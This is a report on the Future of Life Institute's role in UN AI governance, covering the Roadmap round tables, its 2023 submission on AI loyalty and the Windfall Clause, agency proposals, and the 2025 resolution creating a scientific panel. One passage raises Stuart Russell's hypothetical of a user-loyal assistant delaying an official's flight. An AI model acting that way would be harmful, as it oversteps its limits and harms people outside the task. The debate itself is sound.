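# The Future of Life Institute and the United Nations' work on AI governance

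## How the institute joined the UN's work on AI

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation, founded in 2014, that campaigns on the extreme risks of AI. In a statement before the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, FLI gave its purpose as reducing global catastrophic risks from powerful technologies. It drew up one of the first sets of principles for governing AI, the Asilomar AI principles, at a conference in 2017. *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (Bello, 2026), a paper by FLI's lead on multilateral work, says the organisation also funds research, advises governments on regulation and took part in the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. FLI works with the UN because it sees it as the one forum in which every country can join a conversation about AI governance, according to its web page *Global AI governance at the UN*. The United Nations' *Governing AI for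 Humanity* (2024), a report by a group of experts, examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. It found that seven countries had joined all seven initiatives and 118 had joined none.

Since 2020, the UN has produced a series of documents on civilian AI and set up bodies to work on it. The UN's *FAQ* on its new scientific panel gives most of their dates.

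- June 2020: Secretary-General António Guterres presented the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, a plan for the UN's work on digital technology that included an advisory body on AI.
- October 2023: Guterres formed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), a temporary group of 39 experts who gave their final report in September 2024.
- September 2024: Member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation and AI governance, as part of a wider text, the Pact for the Future.
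- August 2025: The General Assembly, where all member states sit, adopted resolution 79/325, which established a scientific panel and a regular meeting on AI.
- February 2026: The Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, who assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI once a year.
- July 2026: Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly forum without regulatory powers. The co-chairs' summary, in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, covers two days of talks.

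FLI came in at the very start of this chain, while the UN was still preparing the Roadmap.

### The co-champion role

The Roadmap grew out of the work of the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which Guterres convened in July 2018 with Melinda Gates and Jack Ma as co-chairs. In June 2019 the panel's 20 members delivered a report with five sets of recommendations. In recommendation 3C, which dealt with AI, the panel said that designers should build autonomous systems whose decisions people can explain and answer for, that audits and certification schemes should check these systems against engineering and ethical standards, and that no one should hand life-and-death decisions to machines.

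The United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), the formal text of Guterres's plan, describes the follow-up to the panel's report. UN staff contacted member states and more than 300 organisations about the report. More than 100 sent feedback, and some volunteered to lead or join discussions on particular recommendations. Fabrizio Hochschild, an Under-Secretary-General who was then special adviser on the UN's 75th anniversary, coordinated the work, which took place in eight online round tables, one of them on recommendation 3C.

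The United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* lists two kinds of participant in each round table, "Champions" and "Key Constituents". Champions coordinated and led the group. The UN chose them from the organisations that had volunteered, based on their experience, their earlier dealings with the panel, and the spread of regions and types of organisation. ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and peace, was a key constituent at the AI table. It described the role as advising on the status and feasibility of the recommendations, to inform a roadmap Guterres planned to present in spring 2020.

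FLI was one of the champions for AI. By its own account it shared the role with the governments of Finland and France, with UN Global Pulse (the Secretary-General's data and innovation initiative), with UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture) and with Hochschild's office. Together they recommended a "multi-stakeholder" advisory body on global AI cooperation, meaning one that would bring in companies, academics and civil society groups as well as governments. The body was to have three tasks:

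1. to build capacity around the world for developing and using AI;
2. to address the lack of representation and inclusiveness in global discussions of AI;
3. to put AI to work for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030 on matters such as poverty, health and education.

The three tasks resemble a development agency's priorities, and none concerns catastrophic risk, which FLI exists to reduce. Whatever FLI argued for at the round table, its group agreed on a text much closer to the UN's existing agenda than to FLI's.

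### What the co-champions added to the Roadmap

Guterres announced in the Roadmap that he intended to create an advisory body on AI. The co-champions' recommendation could have influenced that decision only if it came before the Roadmap, and FLI's dates conflict with the UN's. Bello writes that the Secretary-General named FLI "civil society co-champion for AI" in 2021. If that date is right, Guterres had already publicly promised the body when the group recommended it, and the recommendation would have had no influence on his decision.

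The UN's documents point to an earlier date. According to the UN, the champions led their round tables before the Roadmap was published, and its drafters considered the champions' contributions when writing both the assessment of each recommendation and the closing section with the action points. FLI's list of partners is consistent with this, since Hochschild's office ran the follow-up in 2019 and 2020. The round table almost certainly came before the Roadmap, but Bello's date may refer to a second invitation, to help carry out the Roadmap once it was public. That would fit FLI's description of itself in 2024 as the "designated civil society actor" for the Roadmap's AI recommendations.

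FLI could therefore have had real influence, and there is some evidence that it did. Recommendation 3C, as the Roadmap reproduces it, is about how to design and audit AI systems and does not propose an advisory body. A year later Guterres was planning one, so the idea entered the UN's plans while the round tables were at work. *Artificial Intelligence*, a one-page UN summary of the Roadmap's AI proposals, also lists the same three tasks for the body as FLI's website does, in the same words.

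The match shows that the two texts have a common origin, but not that FLI wrote the UN's summary. FLI could have copied the summary when it later described its own work. Other co-champions could also have written it. Of the six on FLI's list, three were parts of the UN, including the office in charge of the whole follow-up, and two were governments. Much of the advice the UN received therefore came from its own bodies. The panel's AI recommendation had also drawn hundreds of responses, any of which might have contained a similar idea.

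In the Roadmap, Guterres listed three problems. Developing countries were largely absent from the main forums on AI. More than 160 sets of AI ethics and governance principles existed, with no common platform to connect them. And public authorities lacked the expertise to oversee the technology or use it for development. The group's three tasks address the first and third problems. For the lack of coordination, the UN's summary has a separate item, a platform to "lead and facilitate" work on AI.

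The round table seems to have turned a set of design principles into a proposal for an institution with defined tasks, and FLI was one of several parties that led this work. It was the only civil society organisation among the co-champions it names. FLI therefore has a place in the Advisory Body's history, but its role was much smaller than an author's. Bello's statement that the Secretary-General "named" FLI a co-champion could suggest that the UN sought FLI out, but the UN chose its champions from organisations that had put themselves forward.

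### From announcement to Advisory Body

More than three years passed between the Roadmap and the naming of the AI body's first members. This may partly be because the original promise was tentative. *Digital Roadmap*, a digest by eTrade for all, a partnership on online trade and development, ranks the Secretary-General's pledges by the strength of their wording. A coalition on digital inclusion is at the top, under "I will establish", and the AI body is further down, under "I intend to establish". The digest gives a target year of 2021 for the post of technology envoy but none for the AI body.

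The envoy mattered because the envoy's office was to set up the body, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The office was running before its leadership was settled. In a letter to Guterres, the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of digital rights groups, said it had worked closely with the office since its establishment and welcomed an open call for candidates to be envoy. Guterres appointed Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian disarmament ambassador, on 10 June 2022, almost exactly two years after presenting the Roadmap.

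The Advisory Body was not created for another sixteen months, a delay that the search for an envoy cannot explain. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and made AI a higher priority for most governments. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, a month after the Advisory Body was in place. This surge of attention probably did more than a 2020 recommendation to move the UN to act, but that is an inference from the dates.

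The body that emerged also differed from the one planned. Under the Roadmap, as summarised in CADE's *UN Secretary-General to establish AI advisory body*, the members were to include member states, UN entities, companies, universities and civil society groups. They would advise the Secretary-General and the wider world on trustworthy, safe and human rights-based AI, and exchange good practice and views on standards. By 2023 institutions no longer had seats. The call for nominations, in eTrade for all's *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, invited individual experts to serve in their personal capacity and let them nominate themselves. The mandate had also shifted towards analysis and recommendations on the international governance of AI, which is broader than the co-champions' three tasks and leaves more room to address the dangers that concern FLI.

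In a joint letter to Gill in September 2023, some civil society groups objected to the timeframe for nominations and to the lack of information about how the UN would choose among the nominees (Global Partners Digital, *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Without published criteria, nobody outside the UN can tell whether FLI's record as co-champion affected the selection.

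Gill co-led the secretariat of the 2018–19 panel. He later ran the office that set up the Advisory Body, and he was also a member of that body.

### Jaan Tallinn's seat

Another member was Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who co-founded FLI and sits on its board of directors. His biography on FLI's website, *Jaan Tallinn*, mentions his place on the UN body. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists him as co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a British research centre, and does not mention FLI in his entry.

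His seat meant that someone who helped govern FLI took part in the UN's main expert exercise on AI. He had access to the discussions and could bring to them a view of AI risk that FLI shares. The affiliation the UN chose for him also suggests that it wanted somebody from the field of existential risk, the study of threats to humanity's survival.

All members served in their personal capacity, so Tallinn's seat does not show that FLI was represented. Several of his other connections could equally well account for his selection, including his place on the board of the Center for AI Safety, his past membership of the European Commission's expert group on AI and his former role as investor director of the AI company DeepMind. The other members included a senior vice president of Google's parent company, who was co-chair, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and OpenAI's chief technology officer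 at the time. Treating Tallinn's seat as FLI's would mean treating their seats as belonging to their companies.

The final report does not show what influence Tallinn had. The United Nations describes it as representing a "majority consensus". None of the 39 members had to endorse every point, and the report did not commit their organisations. It recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue but, for the time being, no international agency to police AI. Tallinn may have argued for something stronger, or he may have been content with the result.

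FLI could also have tried to reach the Advisory Body from outside, as many organisations did. In 2023 Gill's office invited papers on the questions that the body should address first, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law was among those that responded, with *Our vision for global AI governance*. The consultation grew after an interim report in December 2023. The International Institute for Sustainable Development counts 18 in-depth discussions on particular issues, more than 50 consultation sessions and more than 50 written submissions, from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. FLI does not mention a submission of its own on its page about its UN work, but the page still refers to the September 2024 summit as a future event, so it may be older than any paper FLI sent. FLI's efforts at the time are easier to follow in the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact. It sent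 Gill its proposals for the compact in March 2023, in its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact*.

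## What the institute asked of the UN in 2023

Gill's office collected proposals for the Global Digital Compact from outside organisations under two headings: core principles, and the commitments, pledges or actions that should follow from them. The Future of Life Institute's submission covered only AI and offered four principles, each with one or two actions.

- Risk identification and mitigation: everyone who designs, develops or deploys AI should look systematically for the harm it may do and reduce it. FLI wanted more money for safety research and a risk management system in every organisation involved.
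- Technological partnership: cooperation should come before profits, politics and differences in power. FLI proposed a UN forum on AI open to all countries and a panel of experts.
- Shared benefit and prosperity: AI should improve the lives of as many people as possible and reduce inequality. The UN should publish problems for AI companies to solve, and look into ways of passing some of AI's profits to developing countries.
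- Loyalty: an AI system should put its user's interests first. FLI wanted national and international discussions of trustworthy AI to include this idea.

### Safety research, risk management and UN challenges

Far less was spent on AI safety than on getting products to market, so FLI asked companies, governments and other funders to reconsider how much of their research money went to safety. It also wanted the money spread around the world, to bring in more viewpoints and cover problems that the leading research centres neglect. Because FLI named no sum, share of budget or deadline, funders could easily agree to the request, and it would be hard to check whether they had followed through.

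The institute's proposals on risk management were more specific. It said AI laboratories should secure their systems against leaks, much as biological laboratories work under graded safety levels. It also said organisations should have whistleblower programmes and assess how a system could harm people in different countries and cultures.

For civilian AI, FLI did not insist that these measures become legal duties. They could take the form of hard law, meaning rules that governments can enforce, such as the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal. They could also be soft law, meaning principles, standards and pledges that governments cannot enforce, such as the risk management framework of the US standards institute, NIST. For autonomous weapons, FLI backed a binding treaty. The contact for the submission was Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, FLI's UN representative. According to Future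 of Life Institute's *Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez*, a staff biography, he had published a database of more than 600 soft law programmes on AI.

AI companies would also take on the problems voluntarily. FLI thought that some firms would be willing to help the UN but did not know what it needed and lacked the time to find out. To solve this, it proposed a permanent, expertly chosen list of concrete problems. The ITU already ran something similar, called AI for Good. FLI wanted it to cover all 17 Sustainable Development Goals and to have champions from civil society, universities or business to promote and improve it.

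### Loyalty

The idea of loyalty came from inside FLI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the organisation, was the lead author of *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines an AI system as loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes any that remain visible, and prioritises the user. A year later, the same four people developed the idea as a governance framework in *AI Loyalty by Design* (Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues, 2021).

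Their model is fiduciary duty, the obligation of doctors, lawyers and some other professionals to act in their client's interest. In the medical example FLI gave the UN, a program suggests treatments to a doctor. The hospital may earn more from one treatment and the insurer may save money on another, but a loyal program would suggest whatever is best for the patient, even if the hospital or insurer had paid for the software. FLI wanted the same principle for consumer products. If a company pays the developer of a virtual assistant to favour its goods, the assistant's answers will be skewed and the user may never find out.

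Aguirre and colleagues argue that software could be more loyal than any human adviser, since it presumably has no salary or pride of its own to protect. The conflicts of interest come from the company behind the software, so they propose that the company earn its revenue from people using the assistant, for example through a subscription or the price of a phone, and not from what the assistant recommends. They doubt that disclosure would be enough, because companies would either bury the notice in terms of use that nobody reads or show notices so often that people stopped paying attention.

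The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that a loyal assistant might treat everyone else badly. In his example, a man accidentally arranges dinner with a visiting secretary-general on the same evening as his twentieth anniversary dinner with his wife, and his assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a truly loyal system would reflect its user's values and manners, and would consider other people because its user does. Designers could also set a minimum weight for other people's interests, along with some hard ethical limits. They concede that a user with bad intentions would still use a loyal assistant to pursue them.

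FLI gave a looser answer in the submission, saying that loyalty can come in degrees and that a system could serve several parties or follow general rules such as human rights law. But a program that serves both patient and insurer has the conflict of interest that FLI wanted to remove. FLI's remedy was to disclose the degree of loyalty, though Aguirre and colleagues had thought disclosure too weak by itself.

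Deciding what is in a user's "best interest" is also difficult, because people have several interests, some of which conflict, and a court would need a way to measure them. Aguirre and colleagues suggest the law could separate these hard cases from plain disloyalty, such as a poor recommendation that earns the developer a kickback.

Disloyalty by AI agents is still largely unregulated. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, found no requirement for developers of AI agents to disclose their conflicts of interest. Their example is Amazon's shopping agent, whose users are not told how it weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives. They want legislators to place a duty of loyalty on the companies that build and run agents, since software is not a legal person and has no assets to pay damages. In *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), FLI also keeps the idea of a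 duty of loyalty, but applies it only to AI working in professions that already have fiduciary duties.

### The Windfall Clause

FLI pointed the UN to *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) for a way to share AI's profits. The paper proposed that AI companies bind themselves in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. Making this promise costs a company little while such profits are unlikely, but would be much harder once it had the money.

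The amount a company owes depends on its profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. As with an income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. In the worked example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Amount owed |
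|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | none | $0 |

The company would owe $488.12 billion for the year, just under 10% of its profit. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) show the calculation for each bracket in a longer report of the same name, *The Windfall Clause*, and call the rates illustrative. They found no company in history whose profits had reached 1% of gross world product. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06%, so it would have owed nothing.

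O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost to a company of signing in 2019 at about $649 million in present value, assuming it had a 1% chance of reaching such profits by 2060 and then paid the same amount every year forever. That is roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

One objection is that governments should simply tax these profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but they point out that individual companies can sign the clause without waiting for a political majority. They also think the clause's money can cross borders, whereas tax revenue mostly stays in the country that collects it. They worry, though, that companies would escape the clause through loopholes or creative accounting. Even a contract signed in good faith might fail in court. A law student argues in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* that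 English judges might strike out a term central to recovering adequate damages, as a penalty.

FLI asked the UN to assess the clause as a way to fund the Sustainable Development Goals. The clause was not a realistic way to pay for them, because the goals run until 2030 and the clause pays out only in scenarios that its designers consider improbable. Their example is set thirty years after the goals' deadline. The clause could have helped with global poverty in the distant future.

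FLI was not neutral about the idea either. O'Keefe and colleagues list an FLI grant among the 2020 report's funding sources. FLI later worked on designing a global fund to hold and pay out such profits, and by late 2024 it was turning the project into a separate non-profit (Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*).

### No request for a pause

On 22 March 2023 FLI published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The letter raised the possibility of losing "control of our civilization". It had 27,565 signatures by early May.

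FLI asked Gill for nothing of the kind. It came closest when it said that safety research should take priority over "rapid and uncontrolled deployment". It presented the dangers of AI mainly as obstacles to sustainable development, and justified nearly every proposal by how it would serve the UN's goals. Both documents called for public funding of safety research and for AI that is "loyal", but the letter gave the UN no role.

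Timing may explain some of the difference. The latest date in the submission's footnotes is 10 March, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4, so FLI may have finished most of the text before it settled on the letter. The audience probably mattered more. The UN wanted a compact that would serve its 2030 agenda, and FLI wrote for that purpose, so an official who read only the submission would have had little idea how alarmed FLI was.

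### The consultation with 25 organisations

FLI also consulted other organisations for the Compact. Its *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact* (2023) gives the results of a March exercise with 41 people from 25 organisations, including FLI itself, the AI company DeepMind, the OECD and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute.

The consultation had three rounds. Participants first answered a six-question survey, which produced 224 ideas. Of these, 93 were principles and 63 were commitments or actions; the other 68 seem to be answers to two open questions about the UN's role. FLI's staff then grouped the principles and commitments and put them on an online platform, where participants cast 458 votes and left 56 comments. It ended with a one-hour group call. Participants could give their views anonymously throughout.

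FLI condensed the most popular principles into five: reducing risk throughout a system's life, transparency, accountability, fairness and shared prosperity. Their overlap with FLI's own submission is weak evidence of outside support, because FLI designed the process, took part in it and wrote up the results. Five of the seven actions in its submission appear in the list of prioritised proposals in nearly the same words, and FLI did not publish the votes for each idea. Loyalty is missing from the list, so either FLI did not enter it or too few people voted for it.

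Participants overwhelmingly agreed that the UN should use its one clear advantage, the ability to bring every country together. Developing countries could then present their own views on AI. After that, participants wanted the UN to produce public goods, resources that anyone can use. Their suggestions included a database of AI accidents and a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments. One person proposed that the UN study how AI relates to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

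Participants were less keen on new principles or frameworks that give nobody a reason to comply. Companies could use these to "ethics-wash" their work, making it look ethical without changing it. Some participants also doubted that governments with conflicting interests could agree on guidance that put democracy and human rights first. The warning about principles also applied to this exercise, since the UN had asked for principles and the group came up with five more after FLI's survey had pointed participants to a collection of 158 existing sets.

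Eighteen of the 34 respondents (52.9%) had not known about the Compact process. The results describe them as a "majority of institutions", but there were more responses than organisations, so the percentage must refer to people. Seven of the 41 participants worked at a single Chilean research centre, so the 18 could have come from a fairly small number of institutions. FLI had also recruited the group itself, which makes the result weak evidence about AI governance organisations in general. It is still a poor sign for the UN's outreach that so many specialists had not heard of the process. Eighteen people also had no plans to submit their own response.

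Several people on the final call explained why they had not taken part. Many organisations had nobody free to follow and respond to UN processes. They also could not tell whether the effort would be worthwhile, because they did not know how the Compact would affect AI governance, whether their submission would make any difference to the summit, or what was driving the process. The UN had so many AI initiatives that they were unsure which to choose.

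FLI recommended that the UN appoint organisations as "institutional ambassadors" for particular themes or regions. They would raise awareness and build coalitions, and in return would gain legitimacy and a stronger position among their peers. FLI already had something similar from its time as a co-champion, a role it mentioned in the first paragraph of its letter to Gill.

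## Whether the UN should have a scientific panel, an agency or neither

The Future of Life Institute thought an agency might one day follow the forum and the panel of experts it proposed to the UN in 2023.

Any state could attend the forum, and there would be no limits on what they could discuss. FLI contrasted it with the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which take place under a convention that 67 member states have not joined. Those talks also leave out arms races, the use of such weapons by non-state groups and autonomy in nuclear weapons. FLI called its forum a "multi-stakeholder advisory body", a name from its time as a co-champion, and gave it the same three tasks. But when Guterres formed the Advisory Body seven months later, he appointed individual experts, so countries still lacked the kind of forum FLI wanted.

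FLI argued for a panel because developers and governments were each trying to solve AI's problems alone, and often kept what they learned to themselves to protect a competitive advantage. A body of experts, it said, could agree on an assessment of the most important problems and recommend solutions. FLI compared the panel to the IPCC, but the IPCC assesses research without telling governments which policies to adopt, so FLI was asking for something stronger.

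FLI gave one sentence to the idea of an agency, suggesting that if the panel improved cooperation, the UN might later design one with a mission like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. FLI did not say what powers the new agency should have.

By September 2023 FLI wanted faster action. Its *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) urged the governments meeting in Britain to set up a working group to draft a blueprint for a global agency. The agency would identify risks, promote agreement on standards, such as limits on dangerous capabilities, and help with enforcement. FLI wanted the blueprint ready for the next summit, which it proposed for May 2024, and wanted Britain to act as temporary secretariat. The UN had no part in the plan. FLI also asked Britain to keep autonomous weapons off the agenda, partly because too many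 topics could slow progress on civilian AI. This concern about too many topics is also a good argument against the unlimited forum FLI had proposed to the UN six months earlier.

### How an agency could work

FLI told the governments that no perfect template existed, and referred them to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack and colleagues. The paper proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave each country to regulate its own companies.

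1. States agree on minimum standards for regulating the most capable civilian AI systems.
2. Each state applies the standards to the companies on its territory. The organization checks whether the state is doing this properly and, if so, certifies it.
3. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those states.
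4. After a transition period, the organization can require every state to write these trade rules into its own laws as a condition of certification.

The last step addresses a common weakness of international sanctions: states usually have to act together to punish a violation, and each would rather leave the cost to the others. Here enforcement would happen by default unless states acted together to prevent it.

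Trager and colleagues modeled their proposal on the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and money laundering. They see two advantages over an agency like the IAEA. Governments with leading AI laboratories would not have to admit international inspectors, who might take industrial secrets, and national regulators could respond to violations faster. The IAEA can only refer violations to the Security Council, which may or may not act. Poorer countries that could not afford their own monitoring could ask the proposed organization to do it for them.

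The threat of losing trade works only if the large markets join. The United States and China could probably stay outside without losing much trade, because few countries would give up their AI products. Two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026). Customs officials would also have trouble telling whether a product was made using AI from an uncertified country, since a firm may use AI for anything from design to bookkeeping. Trager and colleagues accept that the scheme first needs enough agreement on minimum standards, and suggest a small group of states could start it. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, a company the scheme would cover. Another, José Jaime Villalobos, later became FLI's multilateral governance lead.

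FLI then paid for more designs for institutions. In *Realising Aspirational Futures*, Jones (2024) invited proposals for institutions to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a system that outperforms human experts at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The institutions had to help keep the world stable with no AGI projects, a single global project or several monitored ones. Jones wrote that without a clear account of how this could work, people would assume it was impossible.

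In July, the Future of Life Institute (2024) announced 16 grants of $15,000 each, enough to pay for papers but hardly for a diplomatic campaign. Ten were for research on how AI affects the Sustainable Development Goals, and six were for work on institutions. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University received one of the six for an international AI agency combined with a "CERN for AI", a shared laboratory like the European one for particle physics. Villalobos received another for a treaty banning "misaligned" AGI, meaning AGI whose goals conflict with people's. FLI was funding rival ideas and had not settled on one.

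### The case for a smaller UN role

The Advisory Body chose a lighter structure. In its final report for the United Nations, it made seven recommendations:

- a scientific panel that would report every year, produce quarterly digests on AI and development, and issue extra reports when new risks emerged;
- a policy dialogue twice a year, where states could also share information about serious AI incidents if they wished;
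- an exchange to compare technical standards and find gaps in them;
- a network to build skills in countries that lack them;
- a global fund for AI;
- a framework for AI data;
- an AI office in the UN Secretariat to connect the other six.

None of these would have the power to enforce rules. The Advisory Body had found that many countries were missing from talks on AI, that existing initiatives did not fit together and that governments often failed to carry out what they had agreed. Meetings, money and coordination can help with all three problems. The Advisory Body also wanted governments to begin with a common understanding of AI, because nobody understood the systems well enough to control them fully. An inspectorate would have had little basis for its judgements without agreed definitions or tests. The Advisory Body left open the option of creating a stronger agency later if the risks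 grew.

Kerry (2024) thought even this went too far. His commentary for the Brookings Institution, *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint*, responded to a draft that leaked in July 2024. He agreed that AI needs international cooperation but did not think this required global governance. He argued that the G7, a group of large rich democracies, had the most advanced AI and therefore the most reason to act, and that small groups of like-minded countries can move faster than 193 states with very different interests. By May 2024, a group of 53 countries supported the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. A network of overlapping groups is also more resilient, because when one stalls, others can carry on. Kerry wanted the UN to concentrate on giving poorer countries access to AI, where its broad membership is a clear advantage.

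One example of progress he cited was President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. An arrangement among a few governments can also collapse when a new leader takes office in one of them.

His argument about data is harder to answer. The IPCC has vast records of weather and climate observations to draw on, whereas only a small group of experts has access to most of the important information about AI. Kerry concluded that the field was not ready for centralised governance. FLI had started from much the same fact, that developers keep what they know to themselves, but concluded that the world needed a panel. A panel that reviews existing research cannot make a company reveal anything, so if secrecy is the main problem, it is a better argument for an agency with legal powers.

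Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single institution could do every kind of assessment. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Oxford University's AI governance initiative published the paper. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, explains how they would divide the work. The UN would bring governments together and build consensus on broad policy questions, which takes time. A separate organisation, relying on academics, would assess the extreme risks of powerful AI more often and pass its findings to the UN.

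FLI's grantee Belfield co-wrote the paper, as did a Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, presumably the one who had represented FLI at the UN the year before. The paper's plan would have left the UN with a panel but moved much of the work on catastrophic risk elsewhere. Britain had already commissioned an international report on the safety of advanced AI. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed FLI's pause letter, chaired it.

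### What the General Assembly created

Canada and France pursued an IPCC for AI before FLI did. In December 2018, more than four years before FLI's submission, they announced plans for an International Panel on AI. The plan became the Global Partnership on AI, which, as Kerry notes, eventually involved 29 governments but sat outside the UN.

UN member states agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a panel and a dialogue but left the details for later. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on those details in 2025, according to the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025). The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) records one consultation with outside groups, on 18 February. Nabil sent the two countries' ambassadors recommendations on behalf of an American taxpayers' group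 in *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role in AI* (2025), and two digital rights organisations published detailed proposals. One of these organisations, Global Partners Digital, does not mention FLI in its account of the talks, *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). This is only weak evidence that FLI stayed out, because the account does not list the participants.

An early draft included an independent committee to help choose the panel's members. By June, a new draft gave states more control over appointments and confined outside groups to a single session of the dialogue, and Global Partners Digital complained about both provisions. The G77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, refused to support that text. They wanted governments to lead and developing countries to get more help with their own AI policies.

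The UN General Assembly adopted the final version by consensus in August 2025 as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. FLI got roughly half of what it had asked for.

| | FLI's request, March 2023 | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | Open to all states, for any AI issue | Open to all states, with companies, academics and civil society groups |
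| Panel members | AI experts, with no number or selection method given | 40 experts in a personal capacity, for three years, with no more than two from any country |
| Panel's task | Consensus assessments of the main AI problems | A yearly report on opportunities, risks and impacts, based on existing research |
| Recommendations | Yes | No: reports are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
| Military AI | Not excluded, and FLI's examples included weapons | Excluded from both bodies |
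| Agency | Possibly later | None |

FLI's greatest setback was probably that the Panel can say a danger is growing but cannot recommend that governments license AI developers or stop a training run. In this respect, the UN's design is closer to the IPCC than FLI's proposal was.

The military exclusion came late in the talks. Global Partners Digital found it in the introduction to the second revision, and Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the third, dated 24 June, explicitly clarified it. Global Partners Digital objected that many systems have both civilian and military uses and could escape scrutiny. The exclusion also rules out work on the arms races and nuclear risks that FLI had given as reasons for a new forum.

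The Global Dialogue meets once a year, half as often as the Advisory Body wanted. It is meant to let governments share what they do and make their rules more compatible. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) welcomes the inclusion of outside groups but points out that meetings in Geneva and New York may create visa and travel problems for people from poorer countries.

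### The Scientific Panel's independence

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Panel, according to the United Nations. Guterres put forward 40 of them, 19 women and 21 men. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that the United States objected to the "nontransparent way" he had chosen them and said it would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian states might influence. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the appointments over a possible conflict of interest, because it said the expert nominated by Russia helped run a state-owned bank (UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). In March 2026 the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

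Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries. In his Council on Foreign Relations article, *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he explains why the Panel's independence was so contentious. The developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the Panel, and rich countries firmly opposed this. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies from influencing it, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

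The IPCC's member governments have adopted detailed rules on conflicts of interest and on how the IPCC prepares and approves reports. Governments could not agree on similar rules for the AI panel, so its co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write them. The panel can work much faster as a result. It reports every year, while an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years. However, the panel's drafts get less review.

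Governments also wanted to limit the UN's influence. Oweke writes that they were unwilling to make the UN's digital technology office the secretariat and preferred to draw on several agencies. According to the UN, Gill and that office now coordinate the secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The UN also says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the Panel's findings need no UN approval.

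The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July. According to The Next Web, the panel warns that time to set common rules is running out, that the more than 40 existing governance frameworks do not fit together, and that developers often test their own systems. Bengio said in a statement released by the United Nations that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

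A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed criticism, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The Panel's report lists its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It does not give the amounts or any conditions, and the Panel had not published its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is no evidence that anyone captured the Panel, but they object that readers have to take its independence on trust.

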